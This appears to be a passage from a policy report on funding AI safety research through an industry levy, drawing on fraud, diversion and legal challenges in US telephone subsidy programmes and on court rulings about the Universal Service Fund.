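| Prize competition | Pays only for results | Rich teams that can afford to lose, or whoever writes the test | Hidden tests and early payments for promising entries |

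The gas institute's experience is a warning against the first option. Its managers preferred quick, practical projects, and safety research needed a protected share of the budget even though gas companies had obvious reasons to prevent explosions. A board of AI developers would probably favour work on product reliability, which customers already pay for. It might also avoid research that could lead to stricter regulation.

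Developers should still have some influence, because they know which problems occur in practice and must eventually use the results. The gas institute's safety committee adjusted votes by sector, so that pipeline managers didn't get twice the influence of gas producers if twice as many of them came to a meeting. An AI fund could similarly give developers, academic researchers and public representatives fixed shares of the vote on its priorities, and leave decisions on individual grants to people with no stake in them.

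California's experience suggests that a government body can spread its money too widely. The Legislative Analyst's Office heard that the agency's long public application process discouraged researchers from applying. A government institute may be the best choice for research on biological weapons or cyberattacks, because the proposals can be sensitive. For most other work, an independent panel would be faster and less likely to change direction after an election.

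Prizes suit problems with a clear test. Suppose a fund offered $10 million for a tool that found planted faults in nine out of ten models. A university team that needed $2 million to compete and had a 10% chance of winning would expect to get back only $1 million, so it wouldn't enter. A developer that had already built such a tool for its own use could enter at almost no cost, and the fund would pay for work already done. Requiring the winner to publish the tool would at least make it available to everyone. Smaller payments for good early designs would help the university team.

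A levy-funded body could reasonably give most of its money through an independent panel and use the other methods where they fit. It should also avoid becoming a laboratory. When the gas institute merged in 2000, the new organisation chose to do mainly its own research rather than commission it. An AI fund that did the same would be competing for money with the outside applicants whose proposals it judged.

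### Ownership and publication

The utility funds handled rights to the results differently. Members of the gas institute got easier access to its technology, EPRI restricted results to sponsors, and California negotiated the rights to each project that had private partners. In California, the Legislative Analyst's Office reported that uncertainty about ownership appeared to discourage some researchers from applying.

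The gas industry had a similar experience after its compulsory charge began to shrink. Under its first voluntary scheme, companies negotiated terms for each project, which was cumbersome. Edelstein reports that later schemes with standard terms chose and started projects much faster.

An AI fund should therefore publish its terms before anyone applies. Researchers could keep ownership of their work but would have to release the code, data and methods for anyone to use without charge. If a result could help an attacker, the fund could delay publication or limit it to qualified laboratories, and set a date to reconsider the decision. A developer that contributed computers or staff should have no right to block an unwelcome finding.

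The state may also want a share of any profits. California law requires the Energy Commission to set terms for potential royalties from funded projects (California Public Resources Code's *Section § 25710*). Royalties make sense for a battery that the public helped to fund, but they would work against a safety fund, because charging developers to use a safety method discourages its use.

### Access to the models

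A university can have a large grant and still be unable to study the most advanced AI systems, because their developers keep them private. Money buys computers and salaries, but only the developer can provide the model. Different kinds of research need different access:

| Research | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests | Ordinary use, with permission to try to defeat its safeguards |
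| Explaining how a model produces its answers | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activity |
| Finding out when a fault appeared | Copies saved at several points during training |
| Studying misuse by real customers | Usage records with personal details removed |

Researchers can do some of this work on models that anyone can download. But a method that works on those may fail on a more capable private model, and researchers can't learn how customers misuse a private model by studying a public one. The 2025 paper *Position* proposed small "analog" versions of the large models, which would only partly close the gap.

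Shared computers give academic researchers only part of what they need. The same 2024 budget law that authorised New York's energy assessment also created a consortium, Empire AI, to build a computing centre for AI research at the State University of New York at Buffalo. A centre like this lets academics run large experiments on models they already have, but it doesn't give them access to anyone else's models.

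A law that created a levy would therefore need to separately require developers to give researchers access to their models. Otherwise a developer could pay its full share and then refuse to let any of the researchers it funded examine its models. It could also give access only to researchers it expected to be friendly, which would let it steer the fund without a seat on the panel.

Developers have good reason to be careful, since anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Researchers could instead work on the developer's own machines, or in a secure government facility, and take away only their results. Illinois already lets developers require that auditors read sensitive documents on the premises. The developer could check the results for secrets before publication, but it should have a fixed time limit, such as 30 days, and the regulator should settle any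 dispute. The law should also stop a developer from cutting off a researcher's access because of what the researcher found.

Giving every grant holder full access to a model would be expensive and risky. The fund could approve access project by project, starting with the least access that would answer the research question. For example, a researcher testing which requests a model refuses doesn't need its weights.

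### Paying evaluators without making them dependent

Evaluators have to be able to report bad results about a developer's model without losing income. Suppose a testing firm earns $10 million a year, including $6 million from one developer. A harsh report could cost it 60% of its revenue. The developer wouldn't have to make any threats, because the firm's staff would already know the risk.

A levy can break this link if the regulator chooses and pays the evaluator, as it should for the scorers of delivery duties. The regulator should set the fee in advance and pay it whether the model passes or fails. The evaluator should not sell consulting to the developer for two or three years before and after an evaluation, since a promise of later work could influence it as much as a fee. The developer could correct factual mistakes in a draft but not change the conclusions.

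The evaluator would then depend on the regulator, which would create a smaller version of the same problem. A regulator that had just allowed a model onto the market might not welcome evidence that this was a mistake. Multi-year contracts, random assignment among qualified firms and a legal right to publish would make it harder for the regulator to punish an evaluator. Having a second firm repeat a few evaluations each year would also show whether the first had missed anything.

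Small markets make random assignment difficult. If only three firms can test for a particular danger and two of them have worked for the developer, the regulator has no real choice. The fund could pay for training and equipment at new firms, as long as it didn't promise them work regardless of quality.

The fund's results need independent evaluation too. The most favourable figures for the gas institute and California's first charge came from people connected with those programmes. The more sceptical reviews came from outsiders: an adviser to the legislature in one case and, for EPIC, a firm working with the utilities regulator. Even they could assess little of what nobody had recorded. An AI fund should require grant holders to report who is using their work for five years after a project ends, and should set aside money for independent checks. Setting aside 2% of a $300 million levy would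 provide $6 million a year for this.

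## Preventing fraud, idle money and diversion

A fund can choose good projects and still waste its money. Recipients may lie about what they delivered or abandon projects halfway. Officials may leave the money in the bank, or a government may take it for something else. Telephone funds have had all these problems, and the most publicized cases were not always the most expensive.

### Phones that nobody used

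Lifeline, the American phone discount for low-income households, pays phone companies rather than customers. The FCC's *T-Mobile Will Pay $200 Million Civil Penalty to Resolve Sprint Lifeline Investigation* (2020) explains that a company receives $9.25 a month for most subscribers and must pass it on, which usually makes a mobile plan free. Customers who never get a bill have no reason to cancel a phone they don't use, and the company has good reason not to remind them, because it receives the subsidy for as long as they stay enrolled.

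More than 2,000 companies also used to decide who qualified, even though they earned money by enrolling people. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2017) compared 3.5 million subscribers with benefit records and could not confirm that 1.2 million of them, or 36%, were in a qualifying programme. Some of these people may still have been eligible, and GAO warned against applying the figure to the whole programme. The FCC moved eligibility checks to a national verification system and in 2019 restricted pay based on enrolments, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

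To deal with unused phones, the FCC lets a company that offers free service claim subsidies only for people who have used it in the past 30 days. The company must warn anyone who hasn't, and remove them if they don't use it within 15 days of the warning. Companies removed about 3.1 million subscribers under this rule in 2018, according to the FCC.

Sprint kept claiming subsidies for about 885,000 people who were not using the service, which at $9.25 each comes to $8.2 million a month. Oregon's utility regulator noticed first. The FCC's *In the Matter of Assurance Wireless USA, LP* (2020) reports that USAC, the fund's administrator, separately found that Sprint's claims in Texas did not match the state's list of eligible customers. Sprint then disclosed that a software fault had hidden more than a million inactive subscribers. T-Mobile, which had merged with Sprint, agreed to a compliance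 plan and a $200 million penalty paid to the US Treasury, about two years of subsidy for the 885,000 people.

The compliance plan did not end the problem. The FCC (2023) obtained another $7.5 million from T-Mobile to settle an investigation into inactive subscribers the company had claimed for after the first settlement. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, also records a $41.7 million settlement with California over the same failure.

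Sprint blamed its software, but another company, Q Link, cheated deliberately. The IRS's *South Florida telecom company and its CEO pay $128 million* (2025) reports that Q Link made false claims from 2012 until at least 2021. The company played customers a recorded message warning that they would lose their Medicaid and food benefits unless they pressed 1 to stay enrolled. After learning that the FCC was investigating, Q Link and its chief executive, Issa Asad, invented phone activity and handed over false records. According to the Justice Department's *Q Link Wireless LLC and Issa Asad to Pay More than $110M*, some of the records showed activity on phones that the FCC held at the time. Asad received a five-year prison sentence. He and the company paid the FCC $109.6 million in restitution and agreed to leave its programmes.

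Both companies had certified their own compliance. The FCC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, proposes in *Open Recommendations from FCC OIG Investigations* (2025) that companies submit usage data with every claim. The FCC replied that this would require a new rule. The proposal is sensible, but Q Link would have sent invented data. A check against an outside source, such as the Texas list, is harder to cheat.

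Smaller sums can attract more attention. In January 2026 the inspector general reported that about $5 million had gone to nearly 117,000 dead subscribers in California, Texas and Oregon (Bloomberg Government, *FCC’s Carr, Newsom Clash Over California Payouts to Dead People*, 2026). That is about $43 each, or less than five months of subsidy. The average is consistent with California's reply that most of them died after enrolling (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Investigating Lifeline Providers as Advocates, Dems Push Back*). Oregon's regulator blames reporting delays and pandemic waivers (Broadband Breakfast, *Oregon Pushes Back on Lifeline Fraud Findings*, 2026). Neither state's explanation accounts for the 16,700 to 39,300 people who were enrolled after they had died. The FCC had already ended California's right to check eligibility through its own system, and in February it proposed new rules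 (FCC, 2026).

### How common the errors are

The US government estimates each programme's improper payments, meaning those that broke the rules or lacked adequate records. The total therefore includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The 2025 figures below come from the FCC's accounts and the 2026 figures from *Federal Communications Commission*, the agency's entry on a federal website about payment errors.

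| Programme | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeline | 9.12% ($75.6m) | 14.45% |
| Older subsidies for rural networks | 3.25% ($62.2m) | 1.82% |
| Replacing insecure network equipment | Not tested | 0.13% |

Inadequate records of phone use account for 73% of Lifeline's 2026 improper payment rate. Broadband Breakfast's *USF Spent $8.4 billion in 2025* puts Lifeline's spending that year at $923 million. At that level of spending, about $133 million in payments would be improper, including about $97 million without good evidence that anyone had used the phone. Much of this may be careless record-keeping. But Q Link faked phone use, so the FCC can't assume the missing records are harmless.

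Confirmed fraud was much lower, at $33.5 million across the whole agency in the latest reporting cycle. Even if all of it came from the Universal Service Fund, it would equal only 0.4% of the fund's annual spending. The $33.5 million is a minimum because it excludes unproven fraud.

The schools programme looks better than Lifeline on improper payments. The FCC's *Performance Audit of Payment Integrity Information Act (PIIA)* (2025) lists the schools programme among three programmes at risk of significant improper payments in 2024, but the FCC has since removed it from that group.

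Recovering overpaid money is slow. In the latest cycle the FCC identified $98.4 million in overpayments and recovered $11.3 million, some of which probably dated from earlier years. A fund would do better to hold back part of each payment until it has checked the work.

### An auditor reads the schools' bills

The schools programme pays between 20% and 90% of a school's internet costs. A school that pays only a tenth of the bill has little reason to bargain, so the FCC forbids companies from charging schools more than similar customers.

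The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin Bell, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025) gives an example of what happens if a company breaks this rule. Suppose the proper price is $1,000 and the school is entitled to a 60% subsidy. The fund should pay $600 and the school $400. If the company charges $1,500, the fund pays $900 and the school pays $600. Todd Heath, a telephone bill auditor, concluded that Wisconsin Bell had overcharged schools in this way from 2002 to 2015.

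Heath sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. An appeals court found enough evidence of overcharging for a jury to consider, according to the Federalist Society. But the suit began in 2008 and still had not gone to trial when the Supreme Court ruled in the case in February 2025.

Wisconsin Bell argued that the Act did not apply, because phone companies had supplied all the money and a private non-profit, USAC, had paid it out. The Act covers a request for money made to a private body only if the government provided at least part of it. The Court unanimously ruled for Heath, because the Treasury had transferred more than $100 million into the fund in the relevant years. About half was overdue contributions, interest and penalties that federal agencies had collected from phone companies. The rest came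 from settlements and criminal restitution. The Court did not decide whether the size of the government's share should limit the damages.

It also left open whether the Act would protect a fund that received no money from the Treasury. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that it would. He cited an earlier case in which a lower court held that the Act did not cover false bills sent to a private trust that paid for cleaning up a polluted site, even though the government had helped negotiate the trust's creation. An AI safety fund run by an industry non-profit with its own bank account would closely resemble that trust.

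GAO reports that the FCC moved the Universal Service Fund's cash from a private bank to the Treasury in 2018, which should help whistleblowers in later cases. For an AI fund, the legislature could remove most of the doubt about whether a false request to the fund counts as a false claim by saying so in the law.

A future court ruling could end private lawsuits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they raise "substantial constitutional questions" about who may enforce federal law. A legislature could prepare for such a ruling by also rewarding tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The government brings those cases itself, so they avoid Kavanaugh's objection.

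The inspector general has found other weaknesses in the schools programme, including fabricated bid documents and conflicts of interest among the consultants who help schools choose a supplier. In 2017 the office recommended that USAC collect and publish the bids, which would let losing bidders and investigators see when a school had rejected a cheaper offer for no good reason. The recommendation was still open eight years later.

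### Broadband that companies never built

In 2020 the FCC held an auction for the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, which pays companies to build broadband networks in places without them. It was a reverse auction, in which the company that asks for the smallest subsidy wins. Nearly 200 bidders won $9.2 billion over ten years to connect 5.2 million homes and businesses.

By January 2025, companies had defaulted on $3.3 billion of this, and 1.9 million of the locations would get no connection through the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the companies blamed rising construction costs. Critics say the auction encouraged bidders to underestimate their costs, and that the FCC did not examine the bidders closely enough beforehand. The auction had also eliminated the other applicants, so there was no runner-up to take over.

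Fines were small compared with the subsidies. The standard penalty was $3,000 for each small census area that a bidder gave up, capped at 15% of its subsidy. In 2023 the FCC proposed fining 22 bidders a total of about $8.8 million, which was about 2.5% of the roughly $344 million in subsidies they had given up.

A fine of that size can make a reckless bid worthwhile. Suppose a company wins a $100 million subsidy with a very low bid, and has a 50% chance of building cheaply enough to make a $20 million profit. Otherwise it will default and pay a $2.5 million fine. On average, the bid is worth $8.75 million to the company. Even with the maximum fine of $15 million, it would be worth $2.5 million.

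The fund did not pay for most of the networks that companies never built, because it pays winners over ten years and only after reviewing a longer application. The main harm was delay for households, which waited for companies that never came. Places where the company defaulted after 6 June 2025 also lost their chance of a grant from a newer $42 billion federal broadband programme.

### Money that nobody spends

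A 2013 survey for the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, covered 64 universal service funds, many of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Together they held more than $11 billion, and over a third had never paid out anything. Some of the laws governing them allowed only fixed-line projects, which were already out of date, and some funds lacked the independence or staff to award contracts.

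Mobile operators pay these levies, so the GSMA had an interest in making the funds look bad. But the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which wanted the funds to spend more, found the same problem in 2018. It estimated that African funds had about $408 million unspent at the end of 2016.

India's fund is the largest example. By 2019 the government had collected roughly 1 trillion rupees for it since 2002 and released about half. The levy goes into the government's general account, and Parliament has to approve each transfer to the fund. The "balance" is therefore mostly a record of what the government owes the fund, and in the meantime the cash has helped to pay for everything else. (This is a separate problem from the long dispute over how much India's phone companies owed.)

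A large balance isn't always idle, because the money may already be promised. GAO reported that the American fund had net assets of more than $9 billion in September 2016, which was more than a year's spending. But the FCC promises rural subsidies up to 15 years ahead and can do so before it collects the money. Its accounts for September 2025 show an uncommitted balance of minus $20.9 billion, because it had promised far more than it had available.

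An AI fund should therefore publish how much cash it holds, how much it has promised to named projects and how much is uncommitted. If it held $400 million and had promised $350 million, only $50 million would be uncommitted. The law could require the fund to reduce the next year's levy by any uncommitted money above, for example, a quarter of its annual budget. This would be simpler than New York's refunds to each company.

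### Fees for emergency calls

American states add a fee to phone bills to pay for emergency call centres, and Congress requires the FCC to report every year on how states spend the money. For 2018 the FCC found that states had collected about $2.7 billion and spent nearly $200 million of it, or about 7%, on other things. New Jersey and New York accounted for most of the diversion.

The reports make diversion visible but have not ended it. New Jersey and New York have appeared in them year after year. The FCC can name a state but cannot make it return the money, and a legislature with a budget gap may accept being named in a federal report in order to keep $90 million.

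States also disagreed with the FCC about what counted as diversion. A police radio, for example, helps with emergencies but may have nothing to do with answering emergency calls. Congress told the FCC to define acceptable spending, and the FCC adopted rules in 2021. An AI law would need the same precision, because a government could describe almost any computer security project as AI safety.

Protecting the money from politicians can make it harder to protect from fraud. As Thomas recounts in *Wisconsin Bell*, Congress kept the Universal Service Fund separate from public money partly so that it would not become "a piggy bank which can be raided". That separation allowed Wisconsin Bell to argue that the money was private. An AI fund would probably be safest in a dedicated Treasury account that officials could use only for the purposes in the statute. A later legislature could still change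 the law, but only openly.

### What the subsidies achieved

A programme can have little fraud and still achieve little, if most of the people it helps would have bought the service anyway. Daniel Ackerberg and other economists estimated in 2014 that the share of low-income American households with a telephone in 2000 would have been about four percentage points lower without Lifeline and a related discount on installation.

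Only about a third of eligible households received the telephone discount at that time. Roughly one subsidised household in eight may have had a telephone because of the subsidy, while the other seven would have had one anyway. At that rate, a discount of $9.25 a month would cost about $74 a month for each household it added. The subsidy left the other seven with more money for other things, but the programme's stated aim was to increase the number of subscribers.

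Mobile phones have probably changed these figures. In September 2017 GAO reported that the FCC did not know how many of the 12.3 million households in Lifeline also had another phone service. Broadband use had also risen among low-income households that received no subsidy, so an increase in subscriptions would not show that Lifeline caused it.

Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied public schools in California and estimated that by 2000 the schools programme's subsidy had increased the number of classrooms with internet access by about two-thirds. Schools bought what the programme was meant to help them buy, but the researchers found no measurable effect on test scores in those early years.

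An AI fund could have the same result. Researchers might use its grants to produce many evaluations and datasets that had no prospect of making a model safer, and auditors would find nothing wrong with the spending. The fund could learn more by choosing grant winners at random from applications that its panel had rated about equally. After three years it could compare the winners with the applicants who lost the draw, many of whom would have found money elsewhere. If both groups had published similar work, the grants would have added little.

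### Checks for an AI fund

The table matches each failure in the telephone programmes with a check that an AI safety fund could use.

| Failure | Check for an AI fund |
|---|---|
| Companies claimed for phones that nobody used | An outside team runs the delivered tool or test before the final payment |
| Bidders won subsidies and then defaulted | The fund pays in stages and keeps a runner-up for large projects |
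| Consultants had ties to bidders | Applicants and reviewers declare their interests, and the fund publishes its reasons for each award |
| Money sat unspent | The fund publishes free and promised balances, and surplus money reduces the next levy |
| States spent emergency fees elsewhere | The statute lists permitted uses, and an outside auditor reports on them every year |
| Overcharging went unnoticed for years | Whistleblowers receive rewards and protection from dismissal |

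Paying in stages limits the fund's loss when a project fails. Suppose a university wins $1 million to build a tool that finds hidden faults in AI models. The fund could pay $300,000 at the start, $400,000 when an outside team has repeated an early result, and $300,000 when the university releases the finished tool. If the university gave up after the first stage, the fund would lose $300,000 instead of $1 million. The first payment has to be large enough to hire people, because a university laboratory can't work for a year on the promise of later money.

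These payments should depend on whether researchers do the work they promised, not on whether they get the result they hoped for. A careful experiment that shows a method doesn't work is useful to other laboratories. If the fund withheld money after such a result, researchers would propose only projects they expected to succeed, or exaggerate their findings.

Whistleblower rewards work best when the sums are large. A reward of 20% of the restitution in the Q Link case would have been almost $22 million. At the same rate, a research assistant who reported that a laboratory had misused $400,000 would get $80,000, which might not make up for a ruined career in a small field. For ordinary grants, protection from retaliation and a confidential way to report would probably matter more than the reward. The fund should also require recipients to report any fraud they discover. The FCC's inspector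 general found that companies in the agency's programmes are often among the first to know about fraud but rarely report it voluntarily.

Some telephone frauds would be very difficult in an AI fund. Lifeline has about 7.4 million subscribers, so nobody can visit them all, and inventing a customer costs a dishonest company almost nothing. At the AI Safety Fund's average of about $455,000 a project, a $300 million levy would pay for roughly 660 projects. Officials could speak to every team and would soon discover if a laboratory didn't exist, so dead or duplicate recipients should hardly be a problem.

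But each failure would matter more. Losing a $30 million grant would cost the fund a tenth of its annual budget, while a phone company gains $9.25 a month from a false claim for one subscriber. The fund could spend most of its $6 million checking budget on a random tenth of its projects, at up to about $90,000 each. That is enough for an outside team to rerun important experiments and compare the payroll with the work. All recipients would need to know that they might be sampled.

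Other kinds of abuse are more likely in research than in telephone service, because the quality of research is hard to judge. A laboratory could deliver code that runs but is useless, much as energy suppliers' contractors fitted insulation that let in damp. It could charge a researcher's whole salary to the fund while the researcher spent half the week on a commercial product. It could also bill two funders for the same work. Several philanthropies already support the same organisations, so double billing would be easy unless every applicant had to list its other grants and the fund compared records with the donors.

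Reviewers are also more likely to favour their friends when nobody can prove that a proposal was weak. In the schools programme, an investigator can compare two prices for the same internet connection. Two interpretability proposals have no such common measure, so a biased decision may look like an honest difference of opinion. To check for bias, the fund could send some applications to a second set of reviewers who don't know the first panel's scores. The auditor could then examine the applications that the two panels scored very differently, although a large difference would not prove favouritism.

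Banning dishonest recipients from future grants would deter universities and small non-profits that depend on the money, but it would do little to deter a large AI developer, for which a $1 million grant is trivial. A developer that falsified its results should have to repay the grant and pay a penalty several times larger, and the fund should publish what the developer did.

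## Securing legal authority for the duty and its administrator

A levy also needs a legal basis that can survive a lawsuit from someone who doesn't want to pay it. Consumers' Research, an American non-profit, has spent years suing over the Universal Service Fund. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected its argument that Congress had given away too much of its power. In 2026 a lower court agreed with it that the FCC had no right to create the fund's administrator.

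### How much Congress must decide for itself

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. Congress can still leave details to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning that it makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. Courts have rarely struck down a statute under this doctrine, and the two examples that the US Supreme Court discussed both date from 1935.

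The case began when Consumers' Research, a phone company and several customers asked the FCC to set the contribution factor for early 2022 at zero instead of 25.2%. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. Oldham (2024), writing for nine of the 16 judges, said Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had passed it on to a private company. The judges held that the combination of these two transfers was unlawful, without deciding whether either was unlawful by itself.

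The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Consumers' Research had argued that any statute that raises money must contain a number, such as a fixed rate or a maximum total. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that the Court had refused in 1928 and 1989 to create a special rule for taxes. She added that such a rule would endanger the charges that fund several bank regulators, and that it would be a poor safeguard because Congress could satisfy it by letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion.

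The majority relied instead on the word "sufficient", which it read as both a floor and a ceiling. Kagan compared the FCC to a friend whom you ask to order sufficient food for five people. A friend who orders 500 boxes of pizza has not followed your instructions. But this ceiling works only if the statute also limits what the money is for. Otherwise, an agency could design an extravagant programme and collect a "sufficient" amount to pay for it. The majority found that limit in the statute's named beneficiaries and in the conditions that each subsidised service must meet.

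The challengers also objected to USAC, the private company that forecasts the fund's costs. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld one that let boards of coal companies propose prices for an agency to approve, reject or change. The majority treated USAC like the 1940 boards because the FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and can revise its forecasts. The Court held that the FCC's power to refuse the forecasts was enough, despite the challengers' complaint that it almost always accepted them. It also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful transfers of power could be unlawful in combination.

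Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, answered that the charge was a tax and that only Congress may set tax rates. The rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change in the statute. In Gorsuch's view, the FCC could decide to give a satellite internet device to everyone who owns a hunting cabin in rural America, and the word "sufficient" in the statute would not rule this out. The rising rate is weak evidence that the FCC is unconstrained, since the shrinking revenue base caused much of the increase. But customers can fairly complain that no elected official voted for the increase.

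### What an AI statute would have to say

The majority could use decades of telephone policy to give meaning to "universal service". "AI safety" has no comparable history, and people use the term for problems ranging from rude chatbots to human extinction. The Court also expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical question. An AI law should therefore be more specific than the telephone law was.

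| Part of the law | Wording open to challenge | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Promote responsible AI" | Find and reduce listed severe harms, such as help with making biological weapons |
| Recipients | "Suitable organisations" | Universities, non-profit laboratories, government institutes, and companies for work they publish |
| Eligible work | "Safety research" | Evaluation methods, interpretability tools and safety datasets that several developers can use |
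| Amount | "Whatever the agency considers appropriate" | Enough to pay for the approved programme and no more, up to a stated rate |

The Court has upheld phrases as vague as "public interest", but only where the rest of the statute gave them a more definite meaning. Drafters should be especially wary of a final clause allowing "other research the agency considers useful", because the majority declined to rule on the telephone law's most open-ended clauses.

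The law doesn't require a numerical limit, but including one would be an easy way to reduce the legal risk. If Congress itself set the levy at 0.3% of AI revenue, the law would probably satisfy the dissenters too. They were less sure that a cap on the total would be enough. The majority also held that this doctrine treats taxes and fees the same way, so Congress would gain nothing under it by calling the levy a fee.

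Delivery duties need the same care, because an agency that could demand any amount of safety work from a developer would have as much power as one that could set any levy rate.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, also warned that giving such broad discretion to officials whom the president cannot dismiss at will would raise a serious constitutional problem. Running the fund through an ordinary government department would avoid this objection but expose the fund to more political pressure.

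### The administrator that Congress never authorised

Within months of losing, Consumers' Research challenged the rate for the last quarter of 2025. Consumers' Research (2025) argued, among other things, that the FCC had no authority to make USAC the fund's permanent administrator. On 15 October 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges agreed, including Andrew Oldham, who had written the 2024 opinion, and Jennifer Elrod, who had joined it.

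The ruling depends on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency create a corporation to act on its behalf only under a law "specifically authorizing the action" (quoted in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by the law firm Wiley). In 1997 the FCC told an association of phone companies to set up USAC. Congress had ordered the FCC to run the subsidies but had never mentioned a new company.

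The FCC argued that USAC only gave advice. The court disagreed, and *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026) notes that USAC bills the carriers, pays out the money and has committees that decide on applications and audits. The FCC also pointed to its general powers and to Congress's approval of a different body to administer Lifeline (Lide and Stokes, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*). The FCC's most promising argument was that Congress had used USAC for two pandemic programmes, but the judges would not treat two temporary measures as permission to run the whole fund permanently. The word "specifically" leaves the FCC little room to argue that Congress approved USAC by implication.

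In *What the Fifth Circuit's USAC Ruling Does, and What It Does Not*, Miner (2026) relays Kevin Taglang of the Benton Institute's observation that the FCC's tight control of USAC helped save the arrangement in 2025, because it showed that no private company was governing. In 2026, according to Taglang, the same control helped show that USAC was acting as an arm of the government and so needed Congress's permission to exist.

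The court cancelled only that quarter's 38.1% rate and sent the matter back to the FCC. It did not order refunds, which could have been very large, since USAC had projected costs of $2.25 billion for the quarter. It also did not tell USAC to stop work, and carriers must keep paying. But Lide and Stokes point out that Consumers' Research has challenged every quarterly rate since the 2025 decision, and that the same reasoning would apply to each of them.

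On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 judges on the court to rehear the case, and consumer groups and a rural broadband association also sought review. Neenan reported the next day that the ruling was due to take effect the following week, which the FCC said could disrupt the fund immediately. The full court may not be sympathetic, given its 2024 vote. But it left the subsidy in place that year while the FCC went to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Consumers' Research v. FCC*.

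Congress could remove this problem with one sentence authorising USAC. Legislators have been working on a wider reform for years. *USF Working Group 'Getting Closer and Closer' to Discussion Draft* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in October a congressional working group was close to a draft.

An AI law should authorise the fund's administrator from the start. It could name an existing agency, or state that a department may establish a non-profit corporation to collect the levy and award grants. A 1996 law similarly authorised the propane industry to create the Propane Education and Research Council, listed safety and research among its purposes, and capped the charge at half a cent a gallon. An agency would need authorisation even to take over an existing industry fund, because the 1945 Act also covers corporations that an agency acquires.

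The law should also specify who appoints and dismisses the administrator's directors. Consumers' Research (2026) argued that USAC's directors and chief executive have enough discretion to count as government officers, whom the government must appoint in ways the Constitution prescribes. The Fifth Circuit didn't need to decide this. Gorsuch had also noted that most of USAC's directors represent groups with a financial stake in the programmes. The same objection would apply to a board of AI laboratories that awarded grants to such laboratories.

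The simplest protection is to let an independent panel recommend grants and a public official make the final decision. To preserve some of the panel's independence, the law could require the official to publish reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

### Paying for speech

A developer might also object that the levy makes it pay for speech it disagrees with. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel such payments, and most of the leading cases concern food advertising.

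In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a Tennessee mushroom company refused to pay a compulsory charge of up to one cent a pound. The money mostly funded advertising for mushrooms in general, but the company wanted to tell customers that its own were better. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, six to three. Four years earlier, it had upheld a similar charge on Californian fruit growers because the advertising was part of a wider scheme regulating how they sold their fruit, whereas the mushroom programme had little purpose except advertising.

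*Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) reached the opposite result. Cattle producers paid $1 an animal for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The Court upheld the charge, again by six to three, because the advertisements were the government's own speech. The Secretary of Agriculture appointed many of the people who designed the campaign, and the department could veto every word. The majority reasoned that citizens can't withhold taxes just because they dislike what the government says, and that the same applies when the money comes from one industry. The dissenters objected that few viewers would realise the government was behind the advertisements.

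No court has applied these cases to an AI research levy. Most of what a fund would buy, such as test software and datasets, is very different from an advertising slogan. Published findings are speech, though, and a developer might object to paying for a finding that its model is dangerous. The levy would be easier to defend as part of a wider system of AI regulation, like the fruit charge, than as a stand-alone programme, like the mushroom programme.

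Requiring officials to approve every publication would strengthen the fund's legal defence, because it could rely on *Johanns*. But it would make the research worse, because officials could suppress findings that embarrassed them. A safer model for research may be the compulsory student fee that the Court allowed the University of Wisconsin to charge in a 2000 case. The fee supported student groups, and the university had to distribute the money without favouring any viewpoint. An AI panel could follow that rule by judging proposals on their methods, and by funding work that might show a danger to be smaller than people fear. Any public warnings should come from a government agency in its own name.

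A duty that makes developers publish opinions would be legally riskier than a levy. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Code and test scores are more factual, so a requirement to publish them would probably fare better in court.

### State charges and the threat of a federal override

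New York and Illinois have shown that states can charge AI developers without waiting for Congress. A federal statute or a lawsuit could still invalidate their charges.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws are listed. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state that stood to lose more in broadband grants than its AI levy raised might well give up the levy.

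Congress can override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations, which also covered taxes and fees aimed at AI systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. The executive order then called for White House advisers to draft a new override, with exceptions that included child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. None of those exceptions would clearly protect a research levy. Congress has not enacted a general override, so state charges remain possible for now.

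A future override might offer the best chance of a federal levy. Developers want one set of rules, and some might accept a national charge in exchange. But if Congress cancelled the state charges without replacing them, the public would lose the little funding it had gained.

Even without an override, the Constitution limits how states tax interstate business. The company must have a substantial connection with the state, though since 2018 it has not needed an office there. The tax may not discriminate against out-of-state companies, and it may apply only to a fair share of the company's business. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services in the United States, including $1.6 billion in New York. A 0.3% levy on its New York sales would cost $4.8 million. The same levy on all its American sales would cost $60 million, and if every state did that, the developer would pay the levy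 50 times on the same revenue.

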